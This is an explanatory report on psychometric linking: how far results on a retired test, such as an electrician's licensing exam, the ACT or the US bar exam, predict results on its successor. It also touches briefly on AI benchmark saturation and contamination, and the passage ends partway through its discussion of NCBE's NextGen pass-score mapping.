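# Whether results on a retired test predict performance on its replacement

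## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Schools, licensing bodies, vehicle regulators and AI developers all replace their tests from time to time. Someone then has to decide how useful the results from the old test still are. Specialists in educational measurement have worked on this problem for decades. It now also comes up with AI models, because companies and governments score them on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers), and many benchmarks soon need replacing.

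In an invented case, Dora, an electrician, passed her region's licensing test last year with 76 points out of 100, against a pass mark of 70. In January the licensing authority replaced that test with a new one. In March she applies for her licence. The authority can accept her certificate or make her sit the new test, which requires a fee and some weeks of work. This report calls the withdrawn test the *retired test* and the new one the *successor test*. A *carry-over* is a decision by the authority to accept the old result where it would otherwise demand the new one.

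The obvious reason to carry over a result from a retired test is that it predicts the result on the replacement. But "predicts" can mean several things, and people arguing about old results often shift from one meaning to another.

### Four different claims

- Translation: a score of 76 on the retired test corresponds to some particular score on the successor.
- Individual pass: a person who passed the retired test would pass the successor.
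- Pass rate: if 80% of a group passed the retired test, about 80% of such a group will pass the successor.
- Ranking: whoever did better on the retired test will do better on the successor.

Suppose Dora and four colleagues sit both tests, and the pass mark is 70 on each.

| Candidate | Retired test | Result | Successor test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 91 | pass | 68 | fail |
| Ben | 86 | pass | 61 | fail |
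| Chloe | 80 | pass | 55 | fail |
| Dora | 76 | pass | 49 | fail |
| Emil | 72 | pass | 40 | fail |

The order of scores is the same on both tests, so the ranking claim holds perfectly, even though the pass rate falls from 100% to zero. A researcher who reported only the rank correlation would give it as 1.0, the highest possible value, and a reader might mistake that for a reason to accept Dora's certificate. Translation also works, at least within this small group: a score of 76 on the retired test corresponds to 49 on the successor. The authority can tell from this translation that Dora would fail.

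If the successor's pass mark were 40 instead of 70, all five would pass with the same scores. Whether a pass on the old test predicts a pass on the new one therefore depends partly on the new pass mark, which is separate from how well the two sets of scores agree.

The pass-rate claim can also hold while the individual claim fails. If five of ten candidates pass the retired test and five pass the successor, but only two pass both, the pass rate stays at 50%. Yet the old result correctly predicts the new one for only four of the ten, the two who pass both tests and the two who fail both. A coin flip would be right for five on average.

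Real changeovers show a milder version of this. When Virginia switched its schools in 1997 from one commercial achievement test to another, the Stanford 9, a sample of pupils took both. Among 596 eighth-grade pupils, mathematics scores on the two tests correlated at 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The state then used the previous year's scores on the old test to predict Stanford 9 results, and compared the predictions with the actual results. *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a National Research Council review of American attempts to connect scores on different tests, reports a close match for the state as a whole, despite substantial variation among districts.

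The same review describes a study in North Carolina, where 2,824 pupils answered questions from the state's mathematics test and from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know. The link between the two tests predicted statewide averages with only modest error. But the researchers had to shift it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) for different ethnic groups, and the National Research Council concluded from this that the link was unfit for predicting individual scores. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average but not in one pupil's score, so Dora's authority could predict next year's pass rate to the nearest percent and still predict Dora's own result poorly.

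### The basic terms

A *pass mark* is the lowest score that passes a test. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional association, uses the more general term "cut score" and describes setting such scores as a process that often relies on judgment. Two tests with the same pass mark of 70 may require quite different things of test takers.

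The *construct* is the ability or property that a test is meant to measure. A driving test is meant to measure safe driving, but the examiner can watch only a few manoeuvres. A test can miss part of its construct, as when a driving test leaves out motorways. It can also measure something outside the construct, as when a written theory test partly measures reading.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that is not measurement error. It depends on who takes the test as well as on the test itself, so a figure from one group may not hold in another. For example, a bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram each time someone steps on it is reliable among adults, whose weights differ by tens of kilograms. The same scale is close to useless among newborn babies, because the error is as large as the differences between their weights.

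The next three terms name ways of connecting scores on two tests, and they differ a great deal in what they license.

*Equating* adjusts scores on two test forms built to the same specification, so that users can treat the scores as interchangeable. If the June version of a driving theory test is slightly harder than the May version, the examiners may count 43 in June as equal to 45 in May. In the handbook chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) explains that equating is the strictest kind of link between scores. Test takers should have no reason to prefer one form to the other. According to an old piece of testing lore retold by the National Research Council, a weak candidate who could choose between two forms of unequal reliability should pick the less reliable one, because it offers a better chance of an undeservedly high score. Even with well-matched forms, the adjustment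 is an estimate, unlike the exact conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A *concordance* is a table that pairs each score on one test with the score on another that the same share of a population reaches. Suppose 30% of the pupils in a school can run a kilometre in under four and a half minutes, and 30% can do more than 25 press-ups. A concordance would pair those two performances, but it would not show that the same pupils manage both. One can draw up such a table for any two tests, even unrelated ones. Moses cites an extreme example from an earlier paper by Neil Dorans, in which a concordance between two columns of independent random numbers has no predictive use.

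The best-known concordance connects the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admission tests. Its tables differ between women and men and among racial and ethnic groups. Dorans attributes much of the difference to content, since mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT total in the comparison and half of the SAT total. An applicant who is much better at mathematics than at reading will tend to do worse on the ACT than a table for the whole population implies.

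*Projection* predicts a score on one test from a score on another, with a stated error. It uses regression, the statistical method of fitting a line through paired measurements. A familiar example, also used in the glossary *Linking and Equating Terminology*, is predicting weight from height. A very tall man is probably heavier than average, but the guess could be off by many kilograms. Projecting test A onto test B gives a different line from projecting B onto A, and projected scores vary less than real scores do. Of the three methods, projection has the loosest requirements. The two tests need not measure the same thing, but the same people must have taken both. It is probably also the method that shows Dora the uncertainty most clearly, because its answer has the form "about 49, give or take 8". Whether that margin is small enough to act on depends on the tests' correlation and reliability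 and on the population tested.

Two more terms come from work on AI.

A benchmark is *saturated* when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest that seems attainable. A spelling test for eight-year-olds would be saturated if adults took it, because nearly all of them would get 19 or 20 out of 20. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and found nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it studied saturated. If the top models are bunched together at a low level, the benchmark has stagnated instead, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

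How close the top scores must be for a benchmark to count as saturated depends on how much noise one assumes. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the standard error of that gap (its likely size from chance alone). They then turn the ratio R into an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the fifth gets 90%. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison, the method counts a test of n questions as if it had only √n, or about 32 in this case. The standard error is then about 7 percentage points, R is about 0.28 and the index is 0.93, which the scheme labels very high saturation. If all 1,000 questions are counted, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, R rises to about 1.6 and the index drops to 0.09, which the scheme labels low. This is an extreme example, but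 when Akhtar and colleagues compared the two ways of counting, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order remained much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92). It is therefore fairly safe to claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but a claim that a particular benchmark is saturated needs to state its assumptions.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: the text developers collect from the web includes the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and worked solutions; question-and-answer sets for later training resemble the benchmark; and some developers add the questions on purpose. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact copies will miss some contamination.

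### Why the reason for retirement matters

Before deciding about Dora, the authority should recall why it dropped the old test. Depending on the reason, a 76 on that test can be strong evidence, or almost none, of how she would do on the replacement.

If the questions leaked, the dates matter. If copies began to circulate in June and Dora sat the test in March, the leak did not affect her result. If she sat it in September, her score mixes knowledge with memory of the questions, and nobody can work out the proportions from the total. Even the ranking is suspect, because some candidates saw the questions and others did not. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) similarly warns that an AI model tested on material it has already seen may look more capable than it is.

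A test can wear out in a similar way without any cheating. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, which, unlike them, had no consequences attached. The National Research Council interprets this as a sign that teaching had gradually shifted towards the state test, making it easier for each new year of pupils. A rise in scores that exceeds the rise in ability is called *score inflation*, and it makes any earlier link between the two tests out of date. Something like this happens to AI benchmarks even when every developer acts in good faith. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), developers keep the techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark, and over time they end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

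Scores at the ceiling are a less serious reason to retire a test. A candidate who scores 99 on an easy test has shown at least that much ability, but the test cannot show how much more they have. Lower scores, such as Dora's 76, mean what they always did. The ranking at the top is no longer reliable, because a lead of one point may be luck. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation need not be bad news, because if the benchmark was a valid measure, saturation means that the models can now do the task.

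Whether an authority can correct results affected by errors in the test depends largely on what records it kept. Suppose the answer key was wrong on ten questions. Well-prepared candidates lost points for right answers, while some weak ones gained points by guessing the answer in the key, so the best candidates' scores are the most distorted. The authority can re-mark the tests and correct every result if it still has the answer sheets, but if it has only the totals, it cannot tell which candidates who scored 76 should have scored 84.

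Intelligence tests have a more predictable defect, because their scores compare a person with a reference sample that becomes outdated. *When Should I Update to the New Revision of a Test?*, a guide by Maglione, Rodin and Kjer from the test publisher Pearson, cites James Flynn's estimate that the average score of the US population rose by about a third of an IQ point a year. At that rate, people score roughly 3 points too high against a ten-year-old reference sample. Converting the scores is easy, but it can change a decision. A person with 72 on the old edition would get about 69 on the new one, and a rule with a cutoff of 70 would treat the two scores differently.

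The last common reason is that the job or the purpose of the test has changed. Suppose electricians in Dora's region now install home batteries, which the retired test didn't cover. Her 76 measures her wiring skill as well as it did last year, but it doesn't measure what she knows about batteries, and no conversion table can add that information. For school tests, the Center for Assessment's *Re-Envisioning Performance Standards Validation* describes setting a new score scale and new performance standards as the best practice after a significant change in content or design.

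It is hard to tell beforehand which changes to a test will matter. NAEP changed several details of its 1984 reading assessment, and its 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Later studies found that very small effects, none big enough to explain the drop alone, had together made a substantial difference. A testing authority that says it has "only updated the format" may be right, but it would need to check whether the update affected scores.

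American professional guidance puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using the old test. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Maglione and colleagues quote, accept that a test need not be retired merely because it is old, but once a newer version exists, anyone who uses the older one must provide evidence that it is as appropriate for that particular use. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists also should not base decisions on test results that are "outdated for the current purpose". By that wording, Dora's certificate could be outdated for a licence to install batteries but not for one to rewire a kitchen.

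## What has to hold for an old result to predict a new one

Dora's authority would like to treat her 76 as though she had earned it on the successor test. It could do so without reservation only if the two tests met the conditions for equating, which are strict. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, discuss five of them, and Dorans, in *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments*, restates the same five for health questionnaires:

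- Same construct: both tests measure the same ability.
- Equal reliability: both measure it equally precisely.
- Symmetry: converting a score from the first test to the second and back again returns the original score.
- Equity: a test taker has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group of people the statisticians calculate it from.

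A redesign can easily break four of the five conditions. Suppose the authority adds questions about home batteries and cuts the test from 100 questions to 40. The new questions change the construct. The shorter length lowers reliability, from 0.9 to about 0.78 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates reliability to test length, even if the remaining questions are as good as the old ones. Equity then fails, because a well-prepared electrician would rather sit the long test, where luck matters less. Population invariance also fails, because the change favours electricians who have fitted batteries for years over those who have only rewired kitchens, so a conversion calculated on one group is wrong for the other. Symmetry still holds, because it depends on the method of calculation.

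Not everyone accepts the whole list. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary from the school of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, regards equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. A conversion between a long and a short test of the same ability can be right on average, but it cannot make the short test as precise as the long one. Luck therefore has more influence on short-test scores, which matters to candidates near the pass mark.

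Even two routine forms of the same test do not meet all five conditions exactly. Frederic Lord showed in 1980 that full equity is impossible unless the tests are parallel (alike in difficulty and precision for every test taker) or free of measurement error. *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2001) therefore treats equity as an ideal and considers how far a given pair of tests falls short of it.

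Moses adds a sixth condition, that people take both tests under the same circumstances. The test's developer controls some of these, such as timing, instructions and scoring, but not others, such as what is at stake and how people prepare. A changeover will usually violate this condition at first, because candidates have years of practice papers for the retired test and few or none for its replacement.

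The ACT, an American college admission test, went through such a redesign in 1989. The company behind it replaced the social studies and natural sciences reading tests with new tests called Reading and Science Reasoning. The two versions were still similar in format, overall difficulty and purpose, but according to Hanson and colleagues their scores were no longer interchangeable. The company drew up a concordance table from a national sample of pupils. It used the table mainly so that the statistics for the class of 1990 could include pupils who had taken only the old version. Pupils who wanted to know how they would have done on the new version got a range of scores instead of a single number.

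### Measuring how much a link depends on the group

Dorans and Holland also proposed a way to measure failures of population invariance. The statistician calculates the conversion once for everybody and once for each subgroup. For a given old score x, the measure is

RMSD(x) = √( Σ wⱼ · [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ

where e(x) is the new score that the overall conversion assigns to x, eⱼ(x) is the one that subgroup j's own conversion assigns, wⱼ is the subgroup's share of the population and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the new test. Say the overall table converts Dora's 76 to 49. A table for electricians who trained at a college would give 52, and one for those who trained on the job would give 46. If the groups are equally large and σ is 12, the RMSD is 3/12, or 0.25.

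Whether 0.25 is a large difference depends on the decision. Moses describes a rule of thumb that a difference matters if it is large enough to change the rounded score. For a licence, a difference matters if it moves someone across the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, Dora would pass by the college table and fail by the other two.

The authority could hardly use separate tables for separate groups, though, because people with the same score would then get different results depending on their group, as Huh and Lee (2009) point out in *The Effect of Different Factors on Group Invariance in a Concordance Context*. They simulated candidates of higher and lower ability taking pairs of mathematics tests with 20 or 60 questions each. The conversion depended more on the group when the tests differed in difficulty or length, as a retired test and its successor often do. At least for tables that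 match percentiles, it depended less on the group when scores were converted from an easy test to a hard one than the reverse. This is mildly encouraging for carry-over because successors are often harder.

### Why a concordance is not a forecast

A concordance can be perfectly accurate about a population and still be wrong about most of the people in it.

Hanson and colleagues showed this with pupils who took the ACT in both April and October 1998. They treated the October reading scores as missing and replaced them with October science scores, converted to the reading scale with a concordance. They built the concordance from 1,500 pupils and tested it on another 1,500. The two subjects correlated at 0.75. Among pupils whose real reading score hadn't changed since April, the converted scores showed changes from about −10 to +10 points on a scale of 1 to 36, roughly as wide as the range of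 real changes among all the pupils. Measurement error would account for a standard error of only about 3.5 points.

To forecast one person's score, the authority needs a projection. For a straight-line relationship, the formula is

predicted Y = mean of Y + r · (σ_Y / σ_X) · (x − mean of X)

where X is the retired test, Y is the successor and r is their correlation. In a more favourable version of Dora's case, both tests have a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a pass mark of 70, and they correlate at 0.8. A concordance converts her 76 to 76, a comfortable pass. The projection gives 60 + 0.8 × 16, or about 73, with a standard error of 6 points. Her chance of passing is about 68%. A colleague who had just scraped through with 70 would have a projected score of 68 and a chance of about 37%.

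The projection is lower because people with high scores on one test have, on average, had some luck or been good at something that only that test measures. For the same reason, predicting old scores from new ones requires a separate formula, and reversing the first one gives the wrong answer. An old score of 80 projects to 76 on the successor, but a successor score of 76 projects back to about 73 on the retired test, because people with high successor scores have also had some luck.

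Projection and concordance converge as the correlation between the two tests approaches 1. According to Moses, a projection halves the uncertainty about someone's new score, compared with guessing the average for everybody, when the correlation is 0.866. A concordance needs a correlation of 0.875 to do the same. Both are high correlations for two differently designed tests.

Hanson and colleagues describe a compromise for colleges that place students by test score. If the cutoff on a writing test corresponds to somewhere between 16 and 18 on the ACT English test, students who score 15 or lower go to the remedial course, those who score 19 or higher go to the standard one, and only those in between take the writing test. Dora's authority could do the same. In the example above, an electrician who scored 90 on the retired test has about a 99% chance of passing the successor, so requiring that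 person to take it would achieve little.

### The chance of passing again

Often the authority knows only that someone passed the old test. The probability that this person will pass its successor can be calculated exactly if both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and both pass marks are at the median, so that half of all candidates pass each test.

Let X and Y be a candidate's scores on the retired and successor tests, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the two scores are jointly normal, one can write

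Y = r·X + √(1 − r²)·Z

where Z stands for everything in the new score that the old one does not predict. Now plot every candidate as a point, with X running across and Z running up. X and Z are independent and equally spread out, so the points form a round cloud with the same density in every direction from the centre. The people who passed the retired test have X above 0 and fill the right half of the cloud, an angle of 180 degrees. Those who pass the successor also fill half of it, but the dividing line is tilted by an angle whose cosine is r. People who pass both tests are in the overlap, which is 180 degrees minus the tilt. Dividing the overlap by 180 degrees gives

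chance of passing the successor after passing the retired test = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians.

| Correlation | Tilt | Chance of passing again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 80% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 86% |
| 1 | 0° | 100% |

It is a coincidence that a correlation of 0.8 gives 80%.

Real scores are never exactly normally distributed, but the formula still works well. When both pass marks are at the median, it also gives the share of all candidates who get the same result on both tests, pass or fail. Hanson and colleagues calculated this share for the ACT mathematics test and five tests from ASSET, a set of college placement tests, at every possible pair of matching pass marks. Agreement should be lowest when about half the candidates pass, so their lowest figures are the ones to compare with the formula.

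| ASSET test | Correlation with ACT mathematics | Lowest agreement found | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical skills | 0.70 | 75% | 75% |
| Elementary algebra | 0.62 | 72% | 71% |
| Intermediate algebra | 0.66 | 73% | 73% |
| College algebra | 0.72 | 77% | 76% |
| Writing skills | 0.52 | 68% | 67% |

Agreement was much higher at extreme pass marks. When the pass mark was an ACT score of 28, even the writing and mathematics tests gave the same pass-or-fail result for 97% of students. Very few students score that high on either test, so nearly all of them fail both, and the high agreement doesn't show that writing is a good predictor of mathematics.

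For pass marks away from the median, one divides the probability of passing both tests by the probability of passing the first. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the integral for this and traces the question to Taylor and Russell, who asked in 1939 what proportion of the applicants selected by a test would succeed. With a correlation of 0.8 throughout, the results are:

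| Pass the retired test | Pass the successor | Chance of passing the successor after passing the retired test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 38% |

The last row shows the typical case of a harder successor. Only 38% of the people who passed the retired test pass the new one, and the imperfect correlation explains little of this, because only 40% could pass even if the two tests ranked everyone identically. Better questions could therefore add at most two percentage points, and an authority that wants a larger improvement would have to move a pass mark.

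### How much of this is measurement error

Suppose the successor measures exactly the same construct as the retired test, and each has a reliability of 0.9. Because each score contains its own error, the highest correlation the two can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, √(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.9. If both pass marks are at the median, about 14% of those who passed the first test would fail the second through error alone, and just as many who failed the first would pass the second.

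A less reliable new test makes this worse. If its reliability is 0.7, the correlation is at most 0.79, and about 21% of those who passed the old test fail the new one. If the two tests also measure different abilities, the correlation is lower than measurement error alone would make it. If those abilities correlate at 0.9 and both tests have a reliability of 0.9, the scores correlate at 0.81 and about 20% fail.

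A retired test can't reasonably be expected to predict every result on its successor, since even retaking the retired test would not reproduce everyone's result. Hanson and colleagues used students who had taken the full ACT in both April and October to show roughly the highest agreement one could hope for. For pass marks near the middle of the scale, agreement was 89%. A retired test that predicts 86% of results on its successor would therefore do nearly as well as one sitting of a test like the ACT does at predicting results on another.

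### Only those who passed matter

Only people who passed the old test ask to carry over their results, so those are the only results the authority has to judge. The two tests correlate less among these people than among all candidates, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

In the example with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, candidates in the upper half on the retired test have old scores with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The error in predicting their new scores is still 6 points, as it was for the whole group, so it is larger relative to the differences between these candidates. This lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.63. Among the top fifth, it would be 0.53.

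If the authority quotes the correlation for all candidates, 0.8, it will overestimate how well the old scores distinguish one certificate holder from another. If it tries out the successor on certificate holders only and finds 0.63, it may conclude that the two tests have less in common than they do. Putting 0.63 into the pass formula would also be wrong, giving 72% instead of 80%, because the formula needs the correlation for all candidates and already allows for counting only the passers.

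Research on hiring has the same difficulty, since employers rarely see how the applicants they rejected would have performed. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* avoids it by assuming that an employer tests applicants and then hires them without regard to their scores. A licensing authority could approximate this by letting some people who failed the retired test take the new one during the trial period.

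### When old scores are at the ceiling

So far, an old score has been equally informative at every level. That is not true of an easy test. The Rasch model, which Moses describes as having one number for each person's ability and one for each question's difficulty, shows why. The probability that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Researchers have also fitted models of this family to AI results.

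Two test takers have abilities of 4 and 6. On a retired test of 200 questions, all of difficulty 0, the first can expect to score 98.2% and the second 99.8%, or about 3.6 mistakes and 0.5. That gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. On 200 questions of difficulty 5, they can expect to score 27% and 73%, a gap more than ten times its standard error. Their abilities differ by 2 units on both tests, but they both get almost every question right on the easy one.

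An old score near the ceiling gives a much vaguer forecast of the new score than a lower one does. If someone gets 197 of the 200 easy questions right, the best estimate of their ability is 4.2, but anything from about 3.0 to 5.3 is within two standard errors. Their expected score on the harder test could be anywhere from 12% to 59%, with the forecast centred on about 30%. If someone else gets 150 of the 200 easy questions right and moves on to a successor with questions of difficulty 2, the forecast is also centred on about 30%, but the range is only 23% to 36%.

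The calculation depends on some generous assumptions, including that nobody guesses. The three-parameter model in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) allows for guessing by adding a minimum chance of success. It also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test takers. If guessing gives everyone at least a 25% chance on each question, as on a four-option multiple-choice test, the expected scores of 27% and 73% become 45% and 80%, and the gap shrinks from 46 points to 35.

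A more serious assumption is that the easy and hard questions require the same ability. Publishers face this problem when they try to put school tests for successive grades on one scale. Pupils progress faster on material they are being taught that year, so the measured growth depends on which grade's questions are used. Moses quotes a description of such scales as a "ruler that bends". If the successor requires a skill that the retired test did not, predictions are less certain than the Rasch model implies, and the old scores cannot be used to estimate how much less.

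### Skill, preparation and luck

For the purpose of carry-over, it helps to divide a score on the retired test into three parts:

score = transferable skill + preparation specific to that test + error

Transferable skill is skill that also helps on the new test. Specific preparation, such as remembering old questions or knowing which topics the examiners always leave out, raises the score only on the retired test.

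Suppose 60% of the variation in scores comes from skill, 30% from preparation specific to that test and 10% from error. If people sat the retired test again, they would bring both their skill and their preparation, so the two sittings would correlate at 0.9 and 86% of those who passed would pass again. On a successor with the same proportions that requires different preparation, only the skill carries over. The correlation falls to 0.6 and the chance of passing again to 70%. The usual check on a test's reliability, repeating it or a similar form of it, would not detect this drop, because preparation is part of what the test consistently measures.

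Preparation also raises the average score, and a correlation doesn't reflect changes in the average. Suppose practising for the retired test had raised every candidate's score by exactly 8 points, and nobody has yet learned to practise for its successor. All scores drop by 8 points, but the ranking and the correlation stay the same. If the standard deviation is 10 and half the candidates used to pass, only about 21% pass now. Score inflation before a changeover can lead to the same drop.

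Dora's certificate would look the same whether her 76 consisted of 70 points of skill and 6 of preparation, or of 60 points of skill, 15 of preparation and 1 of luck. But if the replacement test has the same pass mark of 70 and she has no time to prepare for it, she has an even chance of passing in the first case and will probably fail in the second.

Some preparation carries over. If both tests are multiple choice, a candidate who is good at eliminating wrong answers will score higher on both. This makes the old result a better predictor of the new one, but not better evidence that the candidate can wire safely. To find out how much of the old scores came from preparation specific to that test, the authority would need to compare the new results of people who had practised for the old test with those of equally skilled people who had not.

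## Studies in which the same people take both tests

The most direct way to measure how well old results predict new ones is to give both tests to the same people. If Dora's authority gave the new test to 500 people who had taken the retired one, it could count how many of those who passed the first also passed the second, without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. It could also draw up a conversion table and check whether the table is equally accurate for electricians trained at a college and those trained on the job.

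The problem with these studies is that the second test doesn't count for anything. The people who agree to take it may be keener than those who decline, or more in need of money if the authority pays them. Some won't study, and some will hurry through the long questions to finish sooner. If months have passed since the first test, they will have forgotten some of what they learned. But having recently taken one long exam makes people a little better at taking another.

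Researchers can have half the group take the old test first and the other half take the new one first, so that practice and tiredness affect both tests about equally. A licensing authority can rarely arrange that, because its candidates take the old test to get a licence and the new one as volunteers. It can more easily put some old questions into the new test and see whether the volunteers do worse on them than candidates did when a licence was at stake.

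Low effort on the new test is a particular problem because it may not change the correlation between the two tests. If everyone would have scored 8 points higher with a licence at stake, the correlation is unaffected, but every new score in a concordance built from the study is 8 points too low. An authority that takes its new pass mark from this concordance will pass too many people at the first real sitting, when they are trying.

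### The NextGen bar exam

The bar exam, which law graduates in most of the United States must pass before they can practise, is going through such a changeover now. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes exam material for 54 of the 56 US jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and the territories), and more than 40 of them have used its Uniform Bar Exam. In July 2026 NCBE began to replace this exam with one called NextGen. According to NCBE (2026), 50 jurisdictions plan to switch by July 2028, and the old exam will be given for the last time in February 2028.

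The old exam has 200 multiple-choice questions and separate written parts. NextGen mixes 120 multiple-choice questions with sets of questions about a single case, which may involve advising a client or drafting a document, and three longer tasks that resemble a new lawyer's work. It gives each candidate one score between 500 and 750. Each jurisdiction chooses its own pass mark, which on the old exam was usually between 260 and 270 out of 400. Every state that switched therefore needed a new pass mark, and the first states to switch needed one before anybody had taken the new exam for real.

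Chen, Wang and Kane (2025), three NCBE researchers, describe an NCBE study in which volunteers in 32 jurisdictions took a full prototype of the new exam in October 2024. The prototype took nine hours over two days. Volunteers had to have taken the bar exam that July. NCBE analysed the results of more than 2,000 of them, who resembled past candidates in ability and demographics, and set the new scale so that this group's scores had a mean of 625 and a standard deviation of 35.

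In January 2026 NCBE repeated the study with the finished exam, at five sites in Texas, Florida, New York and Massachusetts. All 1,512 people who started had taken the old exam the previous July. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) compares the two studies.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the old exam | 3 months | 6 months |
| Mean score | 625.0 | 617.5 |
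| Standard deviation | 35.0 | 32.6 |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Standard error of measurement | 11.33 | 11.54 |
| Typical time on a long task | 45 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Share scoring 616 or more | 57.3% | 52.4% |

The second group scored lower and spent about eight minutes less on each long task. NCBE thinks the exam was not the cause, because the people in this group had been away from their studies for longer and had nothing to gain from a high score.

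An earlier trial compared volunteers with real candidates more directly. In January 2024 NCBE tried out new questions on more than 4,000 final-year law students and recent graduates, and included some multiple-choice questions from past live exams. The volunteers answered fewer of the reused questions correctly than real candidates had. NCBE found no sign in response times or skipped questions that the volunteers had stopped trying, and concluded that they were less well prepared.

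NCBE's chapter on these studies does not give the correlation between people's scores on the old exam and on NextGen, which is needed to predict individual results. If the old exam was as reliable as the prototype, the reliability figures imply a correlation of at most 0.9. At that correlation, if scores are normally distributed and 60% of candidates pass each exam, about 12% of those who passed the old exam would fail the new one. The share would be about 16% at a correlation of 0.8 and about 20% at 0.7. The true share is probably above 12%, since NCBE redesigned the exam to test different skills.

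### How 266 became 616

NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches the old pass marks from 260 to 270, point for point, with new ones from 610 to 620, so 266 becomes 616.

NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE)*, a list of questions and answers, says that the table is not a concordance, although it looks like one. A measurement centre at the University of Iowa did make a concordance for NCBE by matching the ranks of people who had taken both exams. NCBE then combined this with several other kinds of evidence.

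One was a standard-setting study, in which experts decide what score is good enough to pass. More than 80 panellists from 43 jurisdictions spent two days training on what a minimally qualified new lawyer can do, then used the Angoff and Hofstee methods. In the Angoff method, panellists estimate how such a lawyer would do on each question, and the estimates add up to a pass mark. In the Hofstee method, they name the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they could accept, and analysts look for a compromise that fits the actual scores.

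NCBE also used the prototype scores to model how many people would pass at each possible passing score. An advisory panel considered all of this alongside the states' policy concerns, and NCBE's trustees approved the result. Neither document gives the weight of each factor, so an outsider cannot work out how far 616 is from the score the concordance alone would have paired with 266.

There are good reasons to mix the evidence in this way. NCBE points out that a concordance gives only one view of how two exams are related, and that the old and new exams use substantially different types of question. A pass mark is also a judgment about what a lawyer needs to be able to do. If the old mark was too strict or too lenient, a new mark set by concordance would be too.

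The drawback is that "266 equals 616" becomes partly a policy decision, though it looks like a measurement. The neat one-point steps are an example. When NCBE recalculated the concordance from the January 2026 data, the table had gaps, and in places several scores on one exam corresponded to the same score on the other.

When the College Board revised the SAT in 2005, it kept reading and mathematics on their existing scales so that colleges could still compare applicants from before and after the change. For the larger 2016 revision, which also removed the penalty for wrong answers, it published concordance tables and told colleges not to treat equal scores on the old and new versions as equivalent.

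### A ten-point range and an eleven-point error

The recommended range, 610 to 620, is narrower than the typical error in one person's score (the standard error of measurement is about 11.5 points). The exam therefore cannot reliably distinguish a candidate whose true level is 615 from one whose true level is 616. Measurement error alone would put a candidate whose true level is 620 below 610 in nearly one sitting out of five.

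A state's choice of pass mark within the range still affects how many people pass. Of the people who took the prototype, 65.5% scored at least 610 and 52.9% scored at least 620. Each extra point on the pass mark therefore lowered the pass rate by about 1.3 percentage points, which would mean roughly 13 more people failing in a state with 1,000 candidates. Changing the pass mark makes the test harder or easier to pass for everyone, whereas measurement error raises some people's scores and lowers others'.

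It is less clear whether the same mapping holds for different groups of candidates. In the January 2026 trial, women averaged 59% on the questions and men 64%. White candidates averaged 65% and Black candidates 54%. NCBE checked whether particular questions favoured men or women of equal overall ability and flagged fewer than 1% of them, but it had too few people to do the same for racial and ethnic groups. None of this tests whether the conversion is the same across groups (its population invariance), and NCBE's chapter gives no separate links for them.

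### The case against the mapping

Besides producing gaps, the second concordance paired old scores with lower new scores than the first had. NCBE reports the direction of this shift but not its size in points. In January 2026, 61.0% of the group scored at least 610, and in October 2024 about the same share, 60.7%, scored at least 613. If the two groups were equally able, these rates suggest a shift of roughly 3 or 4 points.

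NCBE did not change its recommendation. It wrote in its own magazine, The Bar Examiner (2026), that it had used the January trial to "validate—not re-derive" the range. It attributes the shift to low engagement, which is plausible because people spent much less time on the long tasks.

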